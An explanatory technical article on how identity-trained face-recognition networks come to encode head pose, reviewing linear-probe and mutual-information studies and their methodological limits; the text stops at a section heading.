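# How classifiers trained only on identity come to encode facial pose, and how such features are found without labels

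## What does it mean for a classifier to learn pose without being told?

A face-recognition network is a neural network that converts a photograph of a face into a short list of numbers, called an embedding (or, in biometrics, a template). Embeddings are similar for photographs of the same person and dissimilar for photographs of different people. Engineers usually train the network as a classifier. They collect photographs of thousands of people, label each one with the person's name or number, and adjust the network until it assigns the right labels. These identity labels are the only supervision the network receives, and they don't record pose, the orientation of the head.

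In *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016) fitted simple linear models to the embeddings of two face networks. The models predicted yaw, the left-right turn of the head, with an accuracy that surprised the researchers. They describe the theoretical aim of these networks as a representation of the individual that does not rely on pose, setting or image quality. Turning the head does not change who someone is, so one would expect a network trained only to identify people to discard pose.

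*Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) describes the limiting case of this ideal, in which the network maps every photograph of a person to a single point and different people to different points. Real networks do not do this. Let $f$ be the network, $x$ a photograph and $t$ a change that keeps the person the same, such as a turn of the head. Invariance to that change means $f(t(x)) \approx f(x)$. The paper treats the two embeddings as approximately equal if the distance between them is less than $\delta$ times the average distance among embeddings of that person's photographs, for some chosen $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

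Invariance in this sense is a matter of degree. As a face turns, its embedding can move little enough for the classifier to recognise the person and still regularly enough to reveal the pose. This does not explain why the classifier encodes pose, since nothing in its training refers to pose.

### From photograph to similarity score

*The Elements of End-to-end Deep Face Recognition* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2020) divides a face-recognition system into detection, alignment and representation. Detection draws a box around each face. A landmark detector then locates a few fixed points, often the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Alignment moves the picture so that these points fall close to standard coordinates, then crops it.

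The usual alignment is a similarity transform, which rotates, shifts and rescales the flat image as a whole. A point $p$ in the photograph goes to

$$p' = sRp + u,$$

where $s$ is a scale factor, $R$ a rotation within the image plane and $u$ a shift. That gives four adjustable numbers (one scale, one angle, two for the shift) against the ten coordinates of five landmarks, so in general the landmarks cannot all land exactly on their targets. The details vary from system to system. *CosFace* (2018) uses five points and a crop of 112 by 96 pixels. One of the two networks that Parde and colleagues studied comes from *Unconstrained Face Verification using Deep CNN Features* (2015), which aligns on seven points and crops to 100 by 100. *FaceNet* (2015) only shifts and rescales, with no rotation.

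The network, usually a deep convolutional one, maps the crop to the embedding. A common length is 512 numbers, which Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, list for all four of the face-specific networks they compare. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) follows the quantities through a surveillance system, from about two million pixel values in the scene to 12,544 pixels in the aligned crop, 512 numbers in the embedding and a single similarity score. The compression from crop to embedding is about 25 to 1, or roughly 70 to 1 if each pixel counts as three colour values. The paper gives it as roughly 4,000 to 1, which is the ratio from the whole scene to the embedding. The embedding still has room for pose, because a few angles take up very little of 512 numbers.

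During training, one more layer sits on top. The output layer is a linear map from the embedding to class scores, one score per person in the training set. In the networks of Parde and colleagues it has 10,548 outputs; the largest training set that Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, list by number of photographs has 5.8 million of them, showing about 85,000 people. The standard training objective is softmax cross-entropy:

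$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{W_{y_i}^{\top}z_i+b_{y_i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{W_j^{\top}z_i+b_j}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of photographs in a batch, $n$ the number of people, $z_i$ the embedding of photograph $i$ and $y_i$ its identity label. $W_j$ and $b_j$ are the output layer's weights and offset for person $j$, so $W_j^{\top}z_i+b_j$ is that person's score. The softmax fraction turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The loss for each photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct person. It is about 0.69 if that probability is one half and about 0.01 if it is 0.99. Training adjusts the output layer and the network beneath it together to lower the average loss.

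This formula has no term for yaw, so it doesn't directly penalise or reward an embedding for varying with yaw. Pose can affect the loss only through the class scores. The same is true of the margin losses that many current systems use, such as ArcFace, which lower the correct person's score during training but use the same identity labels.

Once training ends, engineers throw the output layer away. Its scores refer to the people in the training set, and a working system has to deal with strangers. It compares embeddings instead, usually by cosine similarity,

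$$\cos(z_1,z_2)=\frac{z_1^{\top}z_2}{\lVert z_1\rVert\,\lVert z_2\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To verify that two photographs show one person, the system checks the similarity against a threshold. To identify someone, it ranks the similarities between the new photograph and every photograph on file. FaceNet dispenses with the output layer even in training: its loss takes two photographs of one person and one of somebody else, and separates the matching pair from the mismatch by a margin of distance. There too, identity is the only label.

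### Yaw, pitch, roll and what alignment leaves

Three angles describe the orientation of a head. Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis, as in shaking the head for "no". Pitch is rotation about the ear-to-ear axis, as in nodding. Roll is rotation about the front-to-back axis, as in tipping an ear towards a shoulder. *Mathematical Foundation and Corrections for Full Range Head Pose Estimation* (2024) sets all three to zero for a straight frontal face, which is the common choice. Parde and colleagues measure yaw from −90 degrees for a left profile to +90 for a right profile, and give upward-looking faces positive pitch. Other sources may reverse a sign or apply the rotations in a different order, which affects the result. Angles from two pose estimators are therefore comparable only if both use the same convention.

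When a head faces the camera, roll is a rotation within the image plane, so the alignment matrix $R$ undoes it. The shift and scale factor remove most differences in the face's location and size in the photograph. No two-dimensional transform can undo yaw or pitch, because those rotations change which parts of the face are visible. At a yaw of 40 degrees, the far cheek narrows, the nose tip moves towards one side, and the eyes sit closer together relative to their distance from the mouth. These changes remain in the crop. After standard alignment, "facial position" therefore mostly means yaw and pitch, plus some roll where the landmark detector made an error. FaceNet's crops also retain roll.

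Some pipelines also correct out-of-plane rotation. *Face Recognition Using Deep Multi-Pose Representations* (2016) re-renders the picture using a generic 3D face model, which reduces yaw before the network receives the image. Flat alignment alone is more common, and it leaves considerable yaw. In CelebA, a large public collection of celebrity photographs with an aligned version, *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation* (2023) reports that over 40 per cent of images lie within 10 degrees of frontal, which leaves roughly half or more turned further. Large turns are rare, with 4.48 per cent of images exceeding 40 degrees.

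Engineers often add mirror images to the training set, as in CosFace. Mirroring changes a yaw of +30 degrees to −30 but keeps the same identity label, so each person appears about equally often turned to the left and to the right.

### Decodable, directional, used

Statements such as "the network has learned pose" run together three claims that need separate evidence.

The weakest is that pose is decodable, meaning that someone can predict it from the embedding better than chance. The usual instrument is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced. An investigator freezes the network, computes embeddings for images of known yaw, and fits

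$$\hat{y} = w^{\top}z + b,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted yaw. With a 512-number embedding the probe has 513 adjustable numbers, and the investigator chooses them to minimise the prediction error, then measures the error on images held out of the fit. "Chance" for an angle means the error one would make by guessing the average yaw every time. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, because they take a reading at some layer without altering the network. Their own probes predicted the classes on which the network had trained, but they point out that any other set of labels would do. Pose is one such set.

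Decodability depends more on the form of the information than on its amount. The photograph contains the pose, and by the data processing inequality no later layer can contain more information about it than the photograph does. Alain and Bengio give the example of a picture of a lion printed as raw hexadecimal code, which contains all the same information but which nobody could quickly recognise as a lion. A linear probe succeeds only where a weighted sum of the embedding's values is enough to recover the attribute. Researchers keep the probe simple because a large nonlinear one might work out the pose from scattered traces, and we would then learn little from its success about how the embedding is organised.

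A stronger claim is that pose has its own direction, a unit vector in embedding space along which embeddings move as the head turns. This is an instance of the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a network represents a concept as a direction, and an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by a strength (Barez, Wu et al., 2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. It could fail for pose if embeddings followed a curve as the head turned from one profile to the other, or if different people's embeddings shifted along different lines.

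A successful probe's weight vector $w$ can differ from the direction in which the embedding moves when the attribute changes. The two coincide only under special conditions. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, where the first is yaw plus brightness and the second is brightness alone. The probe recovers yaw perfectly by subtracting the second from the first, so $w = (1, -1)$. But turning the head changes only the first number, so the embedding moves along $(1, 0)$. Moving the embedding along $w$ instead would darken the picture as well as turn the head.

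The strongest claim is that the classifier uses pose, meaning that changing pose in the embedding changes the classifier's decision. At the output layer, moving an embedding by an amount $\varepsilon$ along a unit vector $v$ changes person $j$'s score by $\varepsilon W_j^{\top}v$, so the move can change the choice between persons $j$ and $k$ only if $W_j^{\top}v$ and $W_k^{\top}v$ differ. A deployed system instead decides whether two faces match by using the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. A change that leaves every class score the same may still alter that angle and turn a match into a non-match, so any claim that pose is used should specify which decision is meant.

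A probe gives no direct evidence that a classifier uses pose. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures the availability of information, not its causal role. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adds that later layers may be unable to exploit information that a probe can decode. In a face classifier, only a linear layer follows the embedding, so a class score could use anything a linear probe can read from it. Finding out whether the trained weights do use pose requires removing or shifting the pose component of the embedding and recording what happens to the decision.

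### Unsupervised training and unsupervised search

The word "unsupervised" is ambiguous here because people apply it to both the classifier's training and the later search for the feature.

A face classifier is an ordinary supervised network whose training is unsupervised only with respect to pose. Human labels can still supply some information about pose indirectly, because landmark detectors learn from images on which people have marked the eyes, nose and mouth, and the layout of those points reveals much about orientation. The standard pipeline uses the landmarks only to position the crop. KPRPE, one of the four face-specific networks that Rubab and colleagues compare, also uses facial keypoints to make recognition more robust to pose, so it is a less clean example of a network that learned pose from identity labels alone.

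Researchers can search for a pose feature with or without pose labels, regardless of how the classifier was trained. A linear probe needs pose labels. Parde and colleagues took theirs from HyperFace, a separate network whose training included pose, so their search depended on pose labels even though their classifier was trained without them. A label-free search uses only the embeddings. For example, principal component analysis finds the directions along which embeddings vary most, and a sparse autoencoder represents each embedding as a few active features from a large learned dictionary.

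A search without labels produces numbered directions or features, without names. Before one of them can be called "yaw", a person has to look at the faces that score high and low on it, or a second model has to describe it, for example a pose estimator whose angles rise and fall with the feature. Barez and colleagues describe both methods in other kinds of network. Early researchers inspected single neurons by hand, and more recent ones train explainer models that put a network's activations into words. A label-free search can therefore find a feature that nobody had thought to label, but identifying that feature as pose depends on the person's judgement or the second model's accuracy.

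## How accurately can pose be read from a face-recognition embedding?

In the face networks for which researchers have published an error in degrees, a linear probe predicts yaw to within roughly seven to nine degrees. How impressive that is depends on which photographs they held out for testing and how large the error from a blind guess would be.

### How a probe experiment works

An investigator fits the linear probe to a frozen network's embeddings of some photographs and tests it on others. The true yaw values have to come from another source, such as a studio session with cameras at known angles or a separate pose estimator. A common measure of the probe's error is the mean absolute error,

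$$E = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lvert \hat{y}_i - y_i\rvert,$$

where $m$ is the number of test photographs, $y_i$ the yaw of photograph $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ the probe's prediction.

The photographs should be split into fitting and test sets by person, so that no one appears in both. Embeddings cluster by person, and people differ in the poses in which they are usually photographed. Suppose a politician appears mostly in frontal portraits and a racing cyclist mostly in profile. A probe fitted to photographs of both could predict "frontal" for anything in the politician's cluster and "turned" for anything in the cyclist's, and score well even if the embeddings contained no pose information. This shortcut fails if the test photographs show people who were not in the fitting set.

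An error in degrees is also hard to interpret without knowing how widely the poses vary. If yaw is spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees, always guessing the mean of 45 gives an average error of 22.5 degrees. If it is spread evenly from 0 to 30, always guessing 15 gives an average error of 7.5. A probe with an average error of eight degrees would do much better than guessing the mean in the first case, but slightly worse in the second. A good experiment therefore reports the error from always guessing the mean alongside the probe's error.

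### Yaw to within eight degrees

Parde and colleagues probed two networks in a 2016 preprint. The 2017 conference version, *Face and Image Representation in Deep CNN Features*, gives the same figures. Network A has ten convolutional layers, about 5 million weights and an embedding of 320 numbers, while network B has about 40 million weights and an embedding of 512 numbers. Both learned to identify people from CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of face photographs, but network B's lower layers started with weights from AlexNet, an earlier object-recognition network. Network A is therefore better evidence of what identity training alone produces, because all its weights come from that training.

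The images came from CS2, a collection of about 25,800 stills and video frames of 500 people in a full range of poses. The researchers dropped 1,298 images for which one of the networks produced no embedding or the HyperFace estimator produced no pose. They fitted the probe to a random 18,000 of the remaining 24,502 images and tested it on the other 6,502, and they repeated this 20 times. Both networks mirror left-facing images before processing them, so the probe predicted how far a head was turned, from 0 to 90 degrees, but not which way.

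The yaw error was 8.06 degrees for network A and 8.59 degrees for network B. The paper doesn't specify how it averaged the individual errors, but these are presumably mean absolute errors. The standard deviation over the 20 repetitions was less than a tenth of a degree for both networks.

The evidence for pitch is much weaker. Most of the faces were close to level, so the researchers had the probe classify each image as within 8 degrees of level or beyond, rather than estimate pitch in degrees. It was right for 77.0 per cent of images with network A and 71.5 per cent with network B. Always answering "level" would also beat 50 per cent, perhaps by a lot, because most images fall in that category, but the paper does not give the exact share. The probe did better at telling stills from video frames, with 87.1 per cent correct for network A and 93.3 per cent for network B. This probably reflects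 image quality, since stills in CS2 tend to be sharper and better lit.

I would not rely too heavily on the exact yaw figures. The paper split the data by image, not by person. With 500 people and about 49 images each, nearly three quarters of a typical person's images were used to fit the probe, so almost every test image showed someone who was also in the training set. Frames from the same video could also have been in both sets. The paper doesn't report the error from always guessing the mean yaw. Because the yaw values came from HyperFace, the eight-degree error measures how far the probe disagrees with HyperFace, on images that HyperFace could process.

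A later experiment shows that a linear probe can also read yaw from the faces of people it was not fitted on. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear regression to the 512-number embeddings of 22,357 images of 3,531 people. They cross-validated by identity, so no person appeared in both the fitting and test data, and the yaw error was 7.35 degrees. The network and photographs also differed from those in the earlier experiment, so one can't conclude that splitting by person has no effect on accuracy.

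### Many weak units

Parde and colleagues also repeated the 2020 probe with random subsets of the embedding's 512 numbers (units). Identification accuracy fell only slightly, and with 16 units the area under the ROC curve was still 0.95, where 1 means perfect separation of matching and non-matching pairs and 0.5 means guessing. Yaw prediction, however, needed nearly half the units to be accurate and was at chance with 32.

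This is because each unit carries very little information about yaw. The responses of 54.7 per cent of units differed significantly between viewpoints, but with over 22,000 images even a tiny effect is statistically significant. On average, viewpoint accounted for 0.2 per cent of the variance in a unit's response, compared with 69.1 per cent for identity.

Units this weak can still add up to a good probe, as a rough calculation shows. If units are uncorrelated and respond linearly, the shares of variance they explain add in a linear regression. At 0.2 per cent each, 32 units would explain about 6 per cent of the variance in yaw and reduce the typical error by only about 3 per cent, while 256 units would explain about half the variance and reduce the error by around 30 per cent. Real units are slightly correlated, so the sums are not exact, but they match the observed pattern well.

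In the 2017 study, Parde and colleagues expected some of network A's 320 features to respond to viewpoint and others not to. They chose the 38 people with at least 20 frontal and 20 profile images. For each person and feature, they used a t-test to check whether the feature's average value differed between frontal and profile images by more than chance would explain. Because this meant 320 tests per person, they lowered the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.05/320, or about 0.000156.

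No feature was consistently sensitive or insensitive to viewpoint, but the share of features that distinguished frontal from profile images varied from person to person. It was 55.31 per cent for one person, just under 10 per cent for the singer Bono and 2.5 per cent for George W. Bush. The researchers suggest that some people have distinctive marks that are visible from any angle, such as Bono's tinted glasses, while others look recognisable in different ways from different sides. The network also verified the seven people with the most view-independent embeddings more accurately than everyone else. In a similar test on 34 people with enough stills and video frames, sensitivity to image type also differed between people.

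Part of this pattern could come from the t-test, which can detect smaller differences when it has more images. The paper sets only a minimum of 20 images per viewpoint, so a person with hundreds of images would show more "view-dependent" features than a person with 40, even if their embeddings moved by the same amount.

If the finding holds up, a single yaw direction can capture only part of how the embedding changes with yaw. A feature that rises as one person turns and falls as another does will look almost unrelated to yaw when their data are pooled. Yet for a linear probe to work on people it wasn't trained on, part of the embedding's shift must be the same for everyone. Together, the two studies suggest that turning the head produces a small shift that most people share, plus a further shift that depends on the person.

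### Bad images have short embeddings

Extreme poses also affect the length of the embedding. When Parde and colleagues ranked all 24,502 images by the distance of their network A embeddings from the origin, the point where every feature is zero, the 129 closest were nearly all poor images, including extreme views, covered faces, blur, distortion and pictures with no identifiable face. (The paper gives 129 images as 0.05 per cent of the set; the correct figure is 0.5 per cent.) Samples from the 20th, 50th and 90th percentiles of distance looked progressively better.

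The researchers judged quality by eye. A short embedding doesn't show which of these problems an image has, so length is a poor measure of pose, though it could warn a system that an image is unreliable. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of both embeddings, so a system that compares faces this way ignores that warning. Many networks also rescale every embedding to length one, so any pose information in those embeddings must be in their direction.

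### How pose compares with other attributes

Identity networks learn many things they are given no labels for, including pose. Liu, Luo and colleagues made an early claim of this kind in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2015). They trained a network to tell apart eight thousand people, using over 160,000 photographs, and then adjusted it to predict attributes such as "smiling" or "moustache". They report that after the identity stage alone, some hidden units already corresponded to race, gender and age, and that skipping this stage made the final attribute predictions worse.

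Unlike pose, race and gender help to tell people apart, so there is an obvious reason why an identity loss would reward encoding them. Liu and colleagues also built CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, which became a standard test for later probes. Head pose is not one of those attributes, which may be one reason why the literature on attributes contains so little about yaw.

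*Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest survey, covering 40 attributes from CelebA and 73 from LFW, another public collection of face photographs. It tested 128-number embeddings from a FaceNet model and 512-number embeddings from an ArcFace model. The probe was a small multi-layer neural network, so its successes show that an attribute is present in the embedding, but not that a weighted sum can recover it. The researchers split the data by person and reported balanced accuracy, which gives the "yes" and "no" groups of images equal weight, so always giving the same answer scores 50 per cent.

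They called an attribute easily predictable if balanced accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on all test images, and predictable if it did so only on the half about which the probe was most confident. By this standard 39 attributes were easily predictable, 35 predictable and 39 hardly predictable. The CelebA results include the following, in per cent:

| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
| --- | --- | --- |
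| Male | 98.9 | 98.4 |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3 | 90.6 |
| Wearing hat | 95.4 | 92.8 |
| Smiling | 80.1 | 71.7 |
| Mouth slightly open | 74.5 | 67.5 |
| Blurry | 74.3 | 68.2 |
| Narrow eyes | 66.5 | 60.7 |

Terhörst and colleagues found that hair, beards and accessories, which a recognition system is supposed to ignore, were easier to predict than the shape of the face, eyes, nose and mouth. They had expected shape to be easiest, since it identifies a person. They also stress that a low score does not prove that an attribute is missing from the embedding. The probe may have been too simple or the examples too few.

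The paper's summary also lists head pose as easily predictable, but the paper did not measure pose. It took the entry from the 2017 study by Parde and colleagues, which did not apply the 90 per cent test. That study's only pose results on a percentage scale are the 77.0 and 71.5 per cent for pitch, and both would have failed it. The ranking therefore adds no evidence on yaw.

Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, looked for attributes in single units. They trained six copies of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, to identify people, and scored the units of every hidden layer by how much they contributed to predicting each of the 40 CelebA attributes. The best single unit predicted gender with 96.2 per cent accuracy, eyeglasses with 96.1 and hats with 96.3. The system of Liu and colleagues, which learned from attribute labels,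 reached 98.0, 99.0 and 99.0 per cent. The gender figure is more informative than the other two, because most people in CelebA wear neither hats nor glasses, so always answering "no" would also score high on those attributes.

This result need not conflict with the 2020 finding that no single unit reveals much about viewpoint, because that finding concerns the embedding alone, whereas Diniz and Schwartz could pick the best unit from any layer of the network. In the last layers, the eight best units predicted most attributes far less well than the whole layer did. Diniz and Schwartz suggest that units there begin to specialise in identification, which spreads the information about an attribute over many units. The best single unit averaged 77.4 per cent over all 40 attributes, so gender and hats are exceptions. The probe also became less accurate in deeper layers for attributes that vary between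 photographs of the same person, such as blur and an open mouth.

Facial expression is perhaps the attribute most similar to pose, because it also changes the visible shape of a face without changing the person's identity. In *Facial expression is retained in deep networks trained for face identification*, Colón, Castillo and O'Toole (2021) used a network that had learned identity from 5.7 million images. They tested it with 4,060 studio photographs of 58 actors, each showing seven expressions from five known viewpoints: frontal, 45 degrees to either side and full profile to either side. They fitted a linear classifier to one viewpoint, then tested it on the other viewpoints with an actor it had not seen. It recognised happiness in 76.8 per cent of cases and fear in 42.0 per cent, with the other expressions in between, compared with 14.3 per cent expected from guessing.

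In the same photographs, viewpoint changed an actor's embedding more than expression did. For every actor, the frontal and 45-degree images formed one group and the full profiles another. The embedding therefore seems to change slowly as the head begins to turn, then faster as the far side of the face disappears. If it changed at a constant rate, the 45-degree images would be expected to fall midway between frontal and profile. A linear probe assumes a constant rate, so this unevenness would make it less accurate. Colón and colleagues grouped viewpoints and did not predict angles, so they report no error in degrees to compare with the earlier ones.

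### Newer networks

All of these results are at least five years old. No probe published in 2025 or 2026 appears to give a yaw error in degrees for ArcFace, for AdaFace (a newer margin loss that takes image quality into account) or for face networks built on transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The older figures may not apply to these models. In the survey by Terhörst and colleagues, most attributes were harder to predict from ArcFace embeddings than from FaceNet embeddings. The gap was small on CelebA but wide on LFW, where the probe had fewer examples to learn from. On LFW, for instance, the probe scored 98.3 per cent for "male" with FaceNet and 83.9 per cent with ArcFace. The researchers suspect that ArcFace's margin distorts the embedding space and makes such patterns harder to learn. It is not known whether the same holds for yaw.

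The closest recent result comes from a different kind of network. *DenseMarks* (2025) describes embeddings of head images learned from points tracked across video, without identity labels. A single linear layer could estimate head pose from these embeddings but apparently not from the raw pixels. The same comparison would be useful for face recognition because it shows how much easier the network makes it to read pose than it already was from the photograph. *DenseMarks* also follows an established benchmark for all three pose angles, training on 300W-LP and testing on AFLW2000-3D. Both datasets are public, so anyone with a frozen ArcFace model could run the same test.

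## Does training build the pose information, or only fail to remove it?

Training probably builds some of the pose information and fails to remove the rest. In the face network with the most detailed published measurements, yaw was easiest to read from the embedding early in training and became harder to read later, while information about identity generally kept rising. Experiments on facial expression and on the pose of objects show that training can make an unlabelled attribute much easier to read than it was in the pixels. The evidence for yaw in a face classifier is less complete, because the main experiment lacks some of the controls needed to settle the question.

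### What a successful probe has to beat

The photograph already contains the pose, so a probe that predicts yaw from the embedding shows only that the network hasn't destroyed that information. To test whether the network made it easier to read, an investigator can fit the same linear probe to the pixels. Turning a head moves the bright and dark regions, and a weighted sum of pixel values can pick up some of this. If the probe does no better on the embedding than on the pixels, the network has not made yaw easier to read with a linear probe.

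A probe may recover pose better from the network's features than from raw pixels even if training contributed nothing. A network with random weights also filters the image, sets negative values to zero and pools over neighbouring regions, and these operations may make pose easier to recover. Running the probe on an untrained copy of the network measures what the architecture contributes. Comparing the identity-trained network with a copy trained on another task, such as recognising landscapes, separates the effect of learning to identify people from the effect of visual training in general.

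### Yaw by layer and over training

Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, followed yaw through two convolutional networks, a ResNet-101 and an Inception-ResNet-v2, both trained only to identify people on the combined MS-Celeb-1M and UMD Faces collections. The test images came from IJB-C, which contains 31,334 stills and 117,542 video frames of 3,531 people in uncontrolled settings. All-in-One, a separate network that estimates pose, age and sex, supplied the attribute labels, so the yaw errors again measure disagreement with another network's estimates.

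The researchers wanted a measure that would work for angles, ages and categories alike, and they chose an estimate of mutual information, which they call expressivity. For features $F$ taken from some layer and an attribute $A$, it is

$$I_\Theta(F,A)=\sup_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{P_{FA}}[T_\theta]-\log\mathbb{E}_{P_F\otimes P_A}\!\left[e^{T_\theta}\right].$$

$T_\theta$ is a small neural network with two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units. It takes a feature vector with an attribute value attached and returns a number. The first average is over genuine pairs, in which the yaw belongs to the photograph, and the second is over shuffled pairs, in which the yaw comes from a different photograph. Training adjusts $T_\theta$ to give genuine pairs high scores and shuffled pairs low ones. If the features contain no information about yaw, the two kinds of pair are indistinguishable and the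 highest value the formula can reach is zero. In theory the formula gives a lower bound on the true mutual information. Dhar and colleagues trained the estimator 16 times for each measurement and averaged the results.

Expressivity is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. As a rough guide, if yaw follows a bell curve both before and after one sees the features, an expressivity of $I$ nats means that seeing them reduces the spread of plausible yaw values to $e^{-I}$ of the original, which would be 23 per cent for 1.48 nats and 55 per cent for 0.59 nats.

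As a check, the researchers also fitted linear probes to features of 3,000 images and tested them on 2,000 others. These are the results for the ResNet, from an earlier layer to the 512-number embedding:

| Layer | Yaw error (degrees) | Yaw expressivity (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Res4a2b (convolutional) | 11.42 | 1.36 |
| Res5a2c (convolutional) | 8.64 | 1.48 |
| Pool5 (final pooling) | 11.57 | 1.23 |
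| FC-L2S (embedding) | 11.65 | 0.59 |

Yaw was easiest to read at Res5a2c, a late convolutional layer, and harder to read in later layers. The pooling layer may account for part of the decline, because it reduces each 7-by-7 map of responses to a single number. That discards where in the crop each feature appeared, including the position of the nose tip relative to the eyes, which is a good clue to yaw. If pooling is responsible, the architecture would cause this part of the loss whatever the network had learned.

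Expressivity halves between the pooling layer and the embedding, but the linear error barely changes. The last step may remove information that only a nonlinear estimator could use. Alternatively, the linear comparison may be unfair, because the pooling layer has 2,048 dimensions and the embedding has 512, but the probe was trained on 3,000 images in both cases. In ordinary least squares with $n$ examples and $p$ predictors, overfitting multiplies the error on new examples by roughly $\sqrt{n/(n-p)}$, which is about 1.78 for the pooling layer and 1.10 for the embedding. If the researchers used plain least squares, as their description suggests, a probe with unlimited data would have had an error of about 6.5 degrees at the pooling layer and 10.6 at the embedding, so the linear measure would also show a sharp loss.

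The two convolutional layers were too large to analyse whole, so Dhar and colleagues picked channels at random, 11 of the 1,024 in Res4a2b and 42 of the 2,048 in Res5a2c. The figures for these layers describe only 1 or 2 per cent of their channels and probably understate what the full layers contain. The apparent rise from Res4a2b to Res5a2c could be due to chance in which channels were picked.

The measurements over training are easier to trust, because they all concern the same 512-number layer. After 25,000 iterations (weight updates), the yaw error was 9.40 degrees and expressivity was 1.13 nats. They were 11.27 degrees and 0.68 nats after 100,000 iterations, and 11.65 degrees and 0.59 nats after 200,000. Most of the loss of pose information had therefore occurred by the halfway point. The error rose by about a quarter overall, but on the bell-curve reading the drop in expressivity would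 mean that the remaining spread grew by about 70 per cent. Overfitting can't explain this gap, because the width of the layer is constant. Some of the lost information was probably in a form that a linear probe had not been using.

Yaw expressivity rose before it declined, peaking within the first 25,000 iterations for the ResNet and the first 40,000 for the Inception network. Dhar and colleagues take this as the stage at which the networks learn a general concept of facial pose. However, "iteration 0" was a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects, with its last layer removed. It is therefore a control trained on another task rather than an untrained network, and its features have 2,048 or 1,536 numbers instead of 512. The rise suggests that training on faces made yaw easier to read than object training had, but the comparison with a random network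 is unknown.

As a pixel baseline for expressivity, Dhar and colleagues averaged the colour channels of each face image and fed the grey values to the same estimator. Yaw expressivity was already high there and in the earlier layers. The researchers don't give the linear probe's error on pixels, or the error from always guessing the mean yaw. Without the second figure, we can't tell whether an error of 11.65 degrees is good or poor. The 0.59 nats is about half the value at 25,000 iterations, which is a lot if training makes the features almost agnostic to pose, as they conclude.

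They also rank the attributes in the embedding as age, then sex, then yaw, and treat this as their order of importance for recognising people. Expressivity can't support that conclusion because, like a probe, it gives no evidence of what the classifier uses. The ranking is doubtful even as a measure of how available each attribute is, because mutual information can't exceed an attribute's entropy. That entropy is at most 0.69 nats for a two-way category such as sex, but can be much higher for an angle or an age. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem for age. It doesn't affect comparisons of yaw's expressivity across layers or iterations on the same images.

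Later work on recognising people by their bodies found a similar pattern. *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender* (2025) applied the same measure to a transformer trained to match people across cameras. Yaw and pitch were most expressive around the fourth and sixth layers, then weakened with depth. Both fell sharply during training, yaw most steeply. In *AttriBE*, Pal, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to three such networks, using 704,999 frames of 2,077 people, and again found that pose peaks in the intermediate layers. But when the task was to match ordinary photographs with infrared ones, the attributes became more expressive all the way through the network. Pal and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on structural cues in this case because infrared images lack colour and texture, so whether a network suppresses pose seems to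 depend on which other cues are available.

### Why readability can rise with depth

A measure of information that goes up from one layer to the next looks like a violation of the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the yaw, $X$ the activity at some layer and $t(X)$ the activity at the next, which the network computes from $X$ alone. The inequality says that

$$I(t(X);Y)\le I(X;Y).$$

Yet expressivity rose from 1.36 to 1.48 nats between the two convolutional layers.

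The inequality compares whole layers, but the experiment sampled 42 channels from the later layer and 11 from the earlier one. The 42 are not a function of the 11, so they can contain more information. More generally, probes and small estimator networks measure how well a limited predictor can do rather than mutual information, and a computation can make the prediction easier.

For example, suppose a layer has two units, $a$ and $b$, which vary independently around zero, and yaw equals their product $ab$. Together the two units determine yaw exactly, but a linear probe on them does no better than guessing the mean, because neither unit is correlated with yaw by itself. If the next layer has a unit that computes $ab$, a linear probe there predicts yaw perfectly, even though that layer contains no more information about yaw than the first.

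Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this idea into a definition. One first fixes a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty about $Y$ given $X$ is then the lowest average log loss that any member of the family achieves,

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right],$$

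and the usable information is the improvement over predicting without seeing $X$ at all:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. If it contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed size, usable information equals the variance in $Y$ that a linear regression explains. A linear yaw probe measures this explained variance, which can rise with depth. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which illustrates the same point as Alain and Bengio's lion in hexadecimal code.

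So "training builds pose information" can be true only in the sense of usable information.

The definition also explains why expressivity is hard to interpret. It is meant to estimate true mutual information, but it does so with a network of limited size, so it falls somewhere between the two notions. Xu and colleagues add that the bias-variance trade-off in neural estimators of this type is poorly understood, and that these estimators are still inefficient for high-dimensional data. Small differences in expressivity, such as 1.36 against 1.48, are therefore weak evidence.

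### An attribute that training does build

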